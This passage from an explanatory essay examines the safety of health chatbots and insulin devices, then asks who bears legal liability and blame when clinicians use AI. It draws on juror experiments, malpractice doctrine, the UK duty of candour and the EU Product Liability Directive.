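In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 5% to 13% of answers unsafe, depending on which of four chatbots gave them. At 5%, someone who asked 20 such questions would have a 64% chance of at least one unsafe answer, if the errors were independent. The insulin software must also give many slightly wrong doses in a year, but it can adjust after later readings, while the chatbot gets no readings that would let it correct its answer after the man closes the chat.

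Companies have since replaced the models in both studies. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes or ask better questions, but someone would have to test them with real families to find out. Medication is a particular worry. In the survey *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT*, 59.1% of respondents said they were likely to ask ChatGPT about medications, but only 29.9% were likely to use it to diagnose themselves. Questions about doses can be as hard as diagnosis, and *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports inaccurate and inconsistent dosing advice for patients with kidney impairment.

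The man can still use a chatbot to understand a leaflet or prepare questions for the pharmacist. He should usually follow its advice to get medical help, because an unnecessary call does little harm, but he should not start, stop or change a medicine on its advice alone. This rule is cautious, but in Bean and colleagues' experiment people tended to underestimate how urgent a problem was, with or without a chatbot.

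### What to expect of people without training

It is reasonable to expect parents to respond to alarms, treat low glucose, keep backup insulin and ask the clinic before changing a safety setting, but only if someone has taught them how. They should not be expected to understand model predictive control or detect a subtle software fault.

Teaching can greatly reduce parents' dosing errors. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* describes a trial in which parents measured their children's daily liquid medicine. In the comparison group, 47.8% of parents were more than 20% off the recommended dose, compared with 5.4% of those who received plain instructions with pictures and had to repeat or demonstrate what they had learned. When nearly half of parents make the same mistake, improving the teaching makes more sense than blaming them.

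Clinicians who prescribe an insulin device should therefore watch parents carry out the emergency steps, keep the pump's backup settings up to date, and help parents teach the grandmother or nursery staff. They don't always have to do this in person, since 81% of the families in the American trial started the device through virtual training.

Manufacturers have to deal with problems that parents cannot see. They could require a clinician's approval for a very low target in a small child, and have the app call a second adult if someone keeps silencing an alarm while the child's glucose stays low. They also have to tell families promptly when a warning may fail. Insulet, which makes Omnipod, first wrote to customers about the torn tubing on 12 March 2026. It wrote again on 10 April to clarify that users might not be able to detect the defect. In the meantime, some parents may have relied on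 an alarm that would not sound.

Regulators can require trials in the age group that will use a device and make companies report injuries. They should also check that recall notices reach families. Insulet sent messages directly to people who activated an affected pod, which is much more likely to work than expecting parents to look up lot numbers on a government website.

Nobody prescribed the chatbot to the man whose mother has knee pain, taught him to use it or gave him a helpline. Companies that offer chatbots for health questions should first test them with ordinary users, as Bean and colleagues recommend, and should make the chatbots ask about other medicines and illnesses before answering. His mother's doctor or pharmacist can also give him an up-to-date list of her medicines and a number to call in the evening.

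## A missed brain bleed: who answers for the harm

When a radiologist and an AI system both read a scan and the patient comes to harm, it is hard to say who should answer for it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues put this question to more than 1,300 members of the public in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. In one of their two cases, a radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, who then sued. The participants acted as jurors and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

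### The same mistake, judged differently

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
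| The AI missed the bleed too, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein adds that jurors who knew the AI's error rates were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had contradicted it.

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but the jurors had some reason to judge it differently. The bleed was probably hard to see if the software missed it too, but if the software found it, the radiologist dismissed a warning.

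The more false alarms the software raises, the less its warning should count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the software flags 36 of these and 96 of the others. Of the 132 flagged scans, 96 (73%) show no bleed, so dismissing those flags would be correct. But a jury sees only a case in which dismissing the flag was wrong, so unless it is told the error rate, it can easily think that the radiologist ignored a near-certain warning.

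The team's next experiment, with 282 participants, used the same case but varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. She missed the bleed in both versions, so the jurors were judging how carefully she worked as well as the outcome. Reading the scan first should also make her less likely to defer to the AI, though it takes more time.

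Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, thinks radiologists now have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, because a disagreement that turns out to be wrong will count against them. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests. Bettelheim (2026) brought the finding to a wider audience in November, reporting in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that such doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Fear of a lawsuit, unlike automation bias, could lead doctors to accept advice they think is wrong.

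### Experiments with an unusual dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment about treatment. Participants read about a doctor who consults an AI system about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher scores suggesting a lower risk of liability.

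*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany. The study included 248 German doctors because German judges usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
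|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans rated the standard dose 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised against it. By 2023, the difference had fallen to 0.42 points, and they rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally. A doctor who gets unusual advice may therefore have little to fear from jurors whichever way she decides. Every group, including the German laypeople whom Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed, gave its lowest rating to rejecting *standard* advice.

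These experiments simplify what happens in court. Participants did not hear opposing experts or discuss the case with other jurors. In the 2020 study, about a third of those who finished the survey failed a comprehension check, although including them did not change the results. Most real claims settle before trial, but lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do.

### What malpractice law would probably say

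A doctor is negligent if she fails to provide the standard of care, roughly the care a competent doctor in her specialty would give. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this principle to eight situations in which an AI recommends a treatment.

| AI recommends | Is the advice correct? | Doctor's response | Result for the patient | Likely liability |
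|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Good | None |
| Standard care | Yes | Overrides | Harm | **Liable** |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Harm | None |
| Standard care | No | Overrides | Good | None |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows | Good | None |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Overrides | Harm | None |
| Nonstandard care | No | Follows | Harm | **Liable** |
| Nonstandard care | No | Overrides | Good | None |

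The doctor is liable only if she departs from standard care and the patient is harmed, regardless of what the AI advised. As Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way to use AI is as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions doctors would have made anyway.

Suppose an AI recommends nonstandard treatment for 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. If the doctor follows it, 30 patients come to harm and have good grounds to sue. If she gives everyone standard care, 70 come to harm but none has a good claim. The law therefore gives her an incentive to choose standard care, which harms 40 more people. Price and colleagues recognised this harm to patients.

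The jurors in the cancer experiments reasoned differently, counting the AI's advice as well as the standard of care. The table may still predict the outcome of a lawsuit better than the experiments do, because a judge can dismiss the case before a jury hears it if nobody disputes that the doctor gave standard care.

The missed brain bleed does not fit the table well. Everyone agrees that the radiologist should have reported a bleed that a competent colleague would have seen, but they dispute whether a colleague would have seen this one. The AI's result is evidence on that question, so it can matter much more in a case about diagnosis than in one about a dose.

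### How using AI could become a duty

The standard of care follows what competent doctors do, so it can change as more of them use AI. That could alter two rows of the table. A doctor who gives nonstandard care on an AI's advice might have a defence if the patient is harmed, and a doctor who overrides correct nonstandard advice might become liable. HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues as expecting the defence to come well before the new liability. The jurors' fairly high ratings for accepting nonstandard advice fit that prediction.

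According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, failing to use AI is not yet negligent. Any change would probably come separately for each use, after regulators, medical societies and guidelines had endorsed a tool. In the US, doctors who keep to an older practice would still have some protection, because courts generally accept a method that a respectable minority of the profession uses.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that once machine-learning systems are shown to diagnose better than doctors, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use them. They warn that this could make care less safe, for instance because doctors who always defer to a system would lose the skill to notice when it has become less accurate. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* raises a similar concern about pressure on doctors to defer to AI against their own judgement.

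Courts could require a radiologist to consult the software without requiring her to obey it. She would have to look again at anything it flags, but could still reject the flag for a good reason. However, if jurors punish nearly every rejection that turns out badly, doctors may see little difference between having to consult the software and having to obey it.

Liability can also affect whether doctors consult AI at all. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* models this choice mathematically, under the current standard of care and under one set by the AI's output. Under both standards, doctors have an incentive to use AI in cases with little uncertainty, even if it adds little, and they may avoid it in more uncertain cases, where another source of information could help most.

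### The first claims

Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (February 2024) described the case law as sparse. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the eight situations, was still warning in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that unclear liability could slow the safe adoption of AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol writes that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received complaints about doctors misusing AI. These early reports do not show that AI caused any harm.

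Two American patients are suing over TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Both had a stroke after an injury to the carotid artery, which supplies the brain. One of them alleges that the system misled her surgeon about the position of his instruments. Acclarent, the company that added AI functions to TruDi, denies the claims, and its owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that on 21 September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over blacked-out parts of documents. The court did not decide who was at fault, but the patients need the company's documents to show what it knew about its system.

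### Liability, blame and answerability

People who ask who is responsible for a missed bleed may mean any of three things.

- **Liability** is the legal duty to compensate the patient.
- **Blame** is the judgement that somebody acted badly and has no good excuse.
- **Answerability** means being the person who can be asked to give reasons for the decision.

Legal liability, the duty to answer for a decision, and blame often fall on different people. A hospital can be liable for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. A radiologist who read the scan carefully twice has to answer for her conclusion, but she may not deserve blame if most of her colleagues would also have missed the bleed. A radiologist who barely looks at a scan deserves blame even if the patient turns out to be healthy, although nobody can sue her for it.

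A hospital that promises staff it will pay any damages has dealt with liability. The patient may still want somebody to explain what happened.

### Could it be nobody's fault?

Some philosophers think AI creates a "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. The argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
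2. A learning system's output depends on patterns that its developers did not choose and its users cannot see, so neither could foresee or control a particular mistake.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for the mistake.

The first step is too strict. A man who lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk does not control the steering, but he is partly responsible for the crash because he should not have lent the car. Similarly, a doctor is responsible for deciding to rely on software, even if she could not have predicted its error. The hospital chose the software and decided how staff would use it, and the developer chose the training data and the threshold for an alert. When AI harms a patient, several parties may therefore be responsible, each for a different choice.

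Someone who chooses to rely on a system is answerable for that choice, but not necessarily to blame, because relying on it may have been reasonable. If the hospital had tested the software well, the staff had used it properly, and the patient was one of the few whose bleed it was bound to miss, then perhaps nobody did anything wrong, just as a well-tested drug can harm someone without anyone being at fault. The patient may still need compensation even if nobody is to blame.

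It is fair to blame a caregiver for relying on wrong advice only if she had enough control over the decision:

- She was free to reject the advice.
- She knew, or could easily have found out, how reliable it was for patients like this one.
- She had the time and skill to check it.
- A competent colleague in her position would have noticed the mistake.

The radiologist in the experiment could probably meet all but the last condition, since she could look at the scan herself. A nurse who needs a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert does not meet the first, so the hospital should answer for it when she follows one. The last condition is stricter than it sounds, because even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. If more than half of experts make a mistake, blaming one of them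 will not prevent the next mistake, so the hospital should change how radiologists receive the suggestions.

### Do doctors take the blame for software?

Many doctors expect to be held responsible when an AI they relied on causes harm. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a colleague trusted a machine's assessment and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. In June 2026, the Medical Protection Society, which defends British doctors against negligence claims, warned that doctors could end up liable for errors in systems that other people built (Arab 48, 2026). Its examples were an AI that misses a lung tumour on an X-ray and one that causes severe bleeding by wrongly recommending a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin.

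The complaint is partly right. A patient usually knows who treated her but not which company wrote the software, and that company can keep its methods secret. However, when the software is wrong, a doctor is negligent only if she failed to do what a competent doctor would have done. In the tumour example, if she read the X-ray herself and missed an obvious tumour, the software is a poor excuse. If no competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, she should win the case, and the patient may get nothing. The warfarin example is weaker, because a routine blood test shows whether the patient needs more of the drug, and a doctor should check the result before raising the dose.

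This defence is harder to make with an opaque system if a court expects the doctor to explain why she trusted the output. Blackman and Veerapen compare AI with clinical guidelines and argue that using an unexplained system doesn't make a doctor less diligent. The comparison is useful because doctors follow guidelines without reviewing all the research behind them. But the committee that wrote a guideline normally publishes its reasons, so somebody can answer for the advice even if the doctor can't. An AI developer that wants doctors to rely on its system in the same way should have to publish comparable evidence.

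### The British duty to explain what went wrong

English law imposes a duty of candour on healthcare organisations. After a serious safety incident, they must tell the patient what they know about what happened and apologise. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) argues that opaque AI can prevent clinicians from fulfilling the purpose of this duty.

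In their invented example, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell, tired and slightly confused. Software rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first. Hours later, she goes into septic shock. An investigation finds that she takes beta-blockers, which had kept her heart rate down, and that the software relied heavily on heart rate. The investigators can't tell why the software gave so little weight to her confusion, and the company refuses to disclose how the model works.

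Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this from ordinary medical uncertainty, in which doctors often don't know why a patient got worse but can investigate how they made their decisions. Here the design of the system prevents that investigation. They think a meaningful explanation would cover the main facts behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable the model is for patients like this one. They do not ask clinicians to explain the mathematics.

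The duty as they describe it does not clearly require all this. The hospital could give an account of the known facts by telling the woman that software rated her as low risk, that staff delayed her care because of that rating, that her beta-blockers probably contributed, and that nobody knows why the software discounted her confusion. Ibrahim and Hudson are defending a broader ethical duty to justify decisions, which is reasonable but goes further than the law.

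They would make the demand for explanation depend on risk:

| Risk | Example | What they would require |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Predicting who will miss an appointment | Ordinary technical testing |
| Moderate | Monitoring a chronic disease | A partial explanation, such as a list of the facts that counted most |
| High | Emergency triage or acute diagnosis | Medically understandable reasons, and records that let investigators examine each case |

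The level of risk depends on how severe the harm could be, whether staff could reverse the decision, how free the clinician is to disagree, and how vulnerable the patients are. Ibrahim and Hudson acknowledge that the partial explanations would have the usual weaknesses of post hoc explanations.

Human reasoning is partly opaque too. An experienced doctor might also have sent the woman to the back of the queue without being able to say exactly why. Ibrahim and Hudson accept this, but say that investigators can question a doctor about her reasons. They can, but the doctor's answer may be a story she put together afterwards. The nurses who invented explanations for sepsis alerts show how easily people do this.

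Software is easier to test than a doctor in one respect. Investigators could enter the woman's data again with a heart rate of 115 instead of 85, or with severe confusion instead of mild, and see whether the rating changed. A doctor can't assess the same patient again with no memory of her. Changing the inputs works even on a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as the hospital has kept the data and the same version of the software, and the company allows the test. The main obstacle in the sepsis example is therefore the company's secrecy.

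Requiring an explanation from every high-risk system may also be too strict. A rule that banned the software in the Swedish breast-screening trial because it gave no medical reasons would have left some women with undiagnosed cancer. Ibrahim and Hudson acknowledge such trade-offs, but they call explanation a condition of using any high-risk system. It would be better to require records and access for investigators in every case, and to let a good trial showing that patients benefit replace the explanation.

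### Suing the software company

A patient who sues a company for negligence has to show that it was careless. Under product liability, she has to show only that its product was defective and that the defect harmed her.

Patients in the US have found the second route difficult, because most courts have treated healthcare software as advice to a doctor who makes the final decision. FDA clearance is usually no defence, however. The Supreme Court allowed patients to sue over devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process, which nearly all AI devices use, in *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996). It blocked most such claims over devices that had passed the much stricter premarket approval process in *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008).

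The EU is making product claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it changes the position of software makers in several ways:

- Software counts as a product, including AI and programs that run online. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity does not.
- A company can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or that arises from what the system learns after sale, as long as the company still controls the product.
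- Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it does not comply, they presume that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely.

Under the last two rules, a company can no longer count on a patient losing her case because its system is secret or too complex for her to understand. Older products generally stay under the previous rules, from 1985.

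The Directive would still not help every patient with a missed bleed. If the software found the bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, the product worked, and the patient has to sue the radiologist or the hospital. If the software missed the bleed, the patient must show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If its maker openly states that it misses 5% of bleeds, it is not necessarily defective because it missed hers. She would have a much stronger case if it missed 30% in patients like her and the company had given no warning. National law still governs claims based on a doctor's or hospital's fault, because the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

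The UK is no longer bound by EU directives. The Medical Protection Society wants the government to treat AI as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers share liability. According to Arab 48, the health department said it would consider the proposal, and NHS Resolution is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

### Who should pay, and who should explain?

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that some doctors want the law to protect them from liability for AI's mistakes. Others would move part or all of the cost to hospitals and developers. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their system. They would shift liability to the developer if it withholds the information a hospital needs to adapt and monitor the software.

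| Proposal | Who would pay | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield for doctors | Somebody else, or nobody | Doctors can disagree with AI without fear | Careless doctors are protected too |
| Product liability for software | The developer, if the product is defective | Rewards safer design | Does not cover poor use of a good product |
| Hospital liability (Price and Cohen) | The hospital, or a developer that keeps secrets | One organisation has reason to test and monitor the software | Small hospitals may lack the expertise |
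| Shared accountability (Ibrahim and Hudson) | Clinicians, institutions and developers | Developers must provide tools for investigating errors | Does not say how to divide the cost |
| Agreement by the developer | The developer | Shows that it trusts its product | Depends on the developer's willingness |

Digital Diagnostics, which makes software that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries its system causes.

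Price and Cohen's proposal seems the best starting point for hospital care. AI systems can perform very differently between places, and only the hospital can check how well a system works on its own patients. The hospital also sets the alert threshold, decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, and writes the rules about overriding the system. An injured patient would have one organisation to sue, and the hospital could then recover money from the developer under their contract.

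The rule has to cover all negligent injuries, with or without AI. Suppose doctors, a hospital and developers each pay for 30 of 90 injuries a year. A new AI system would cut the total to 50, but if buying it made the hospital take over the doctors' share, the hospital would pay for 33. It would be better off without the system, even though 40 fewer patients would be harmed. If the hospital already paid the doctors' share, the system would cut the number of injuries it pays for from 60 to 33, and it would have good reason to buy.

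This proposal leaves some people out. A patient whose injury was nobody's fault would still get nothing, unless the country also had a fund that compensates patients without proof of negligence. If a man follows a chatbot's advice about his mother's tablets and she is harmed, there is no hospital to claim against, so a claim would have to be against the developer, or possibly against him.

Money also doesn't settle who has to give reasons. An article in Asharq Al-Awsat divides the duties sensibly: the company explains what the system can do and its known risks, the hospital trains the staff and checks that the system suits its patients, and the doctor uses it for its intended purpose and reports faults. Each can then answer for their own part. The article adds that a doctor's supervision means little unless she has the time and authority to reject the advice.

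The radiologist is responsible for explaining what she did with the flag. Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and "the AI said so" should not count as a reason. A note such as "flagged area reviewed, looks like calcium, no bleed" takes ten seconds to write. If she is wrong, a jury can judge her reasoning as well as the outcome. The hospital can also use a few hundred such notes to find out whether the software keeps mistaking calcium for blood.
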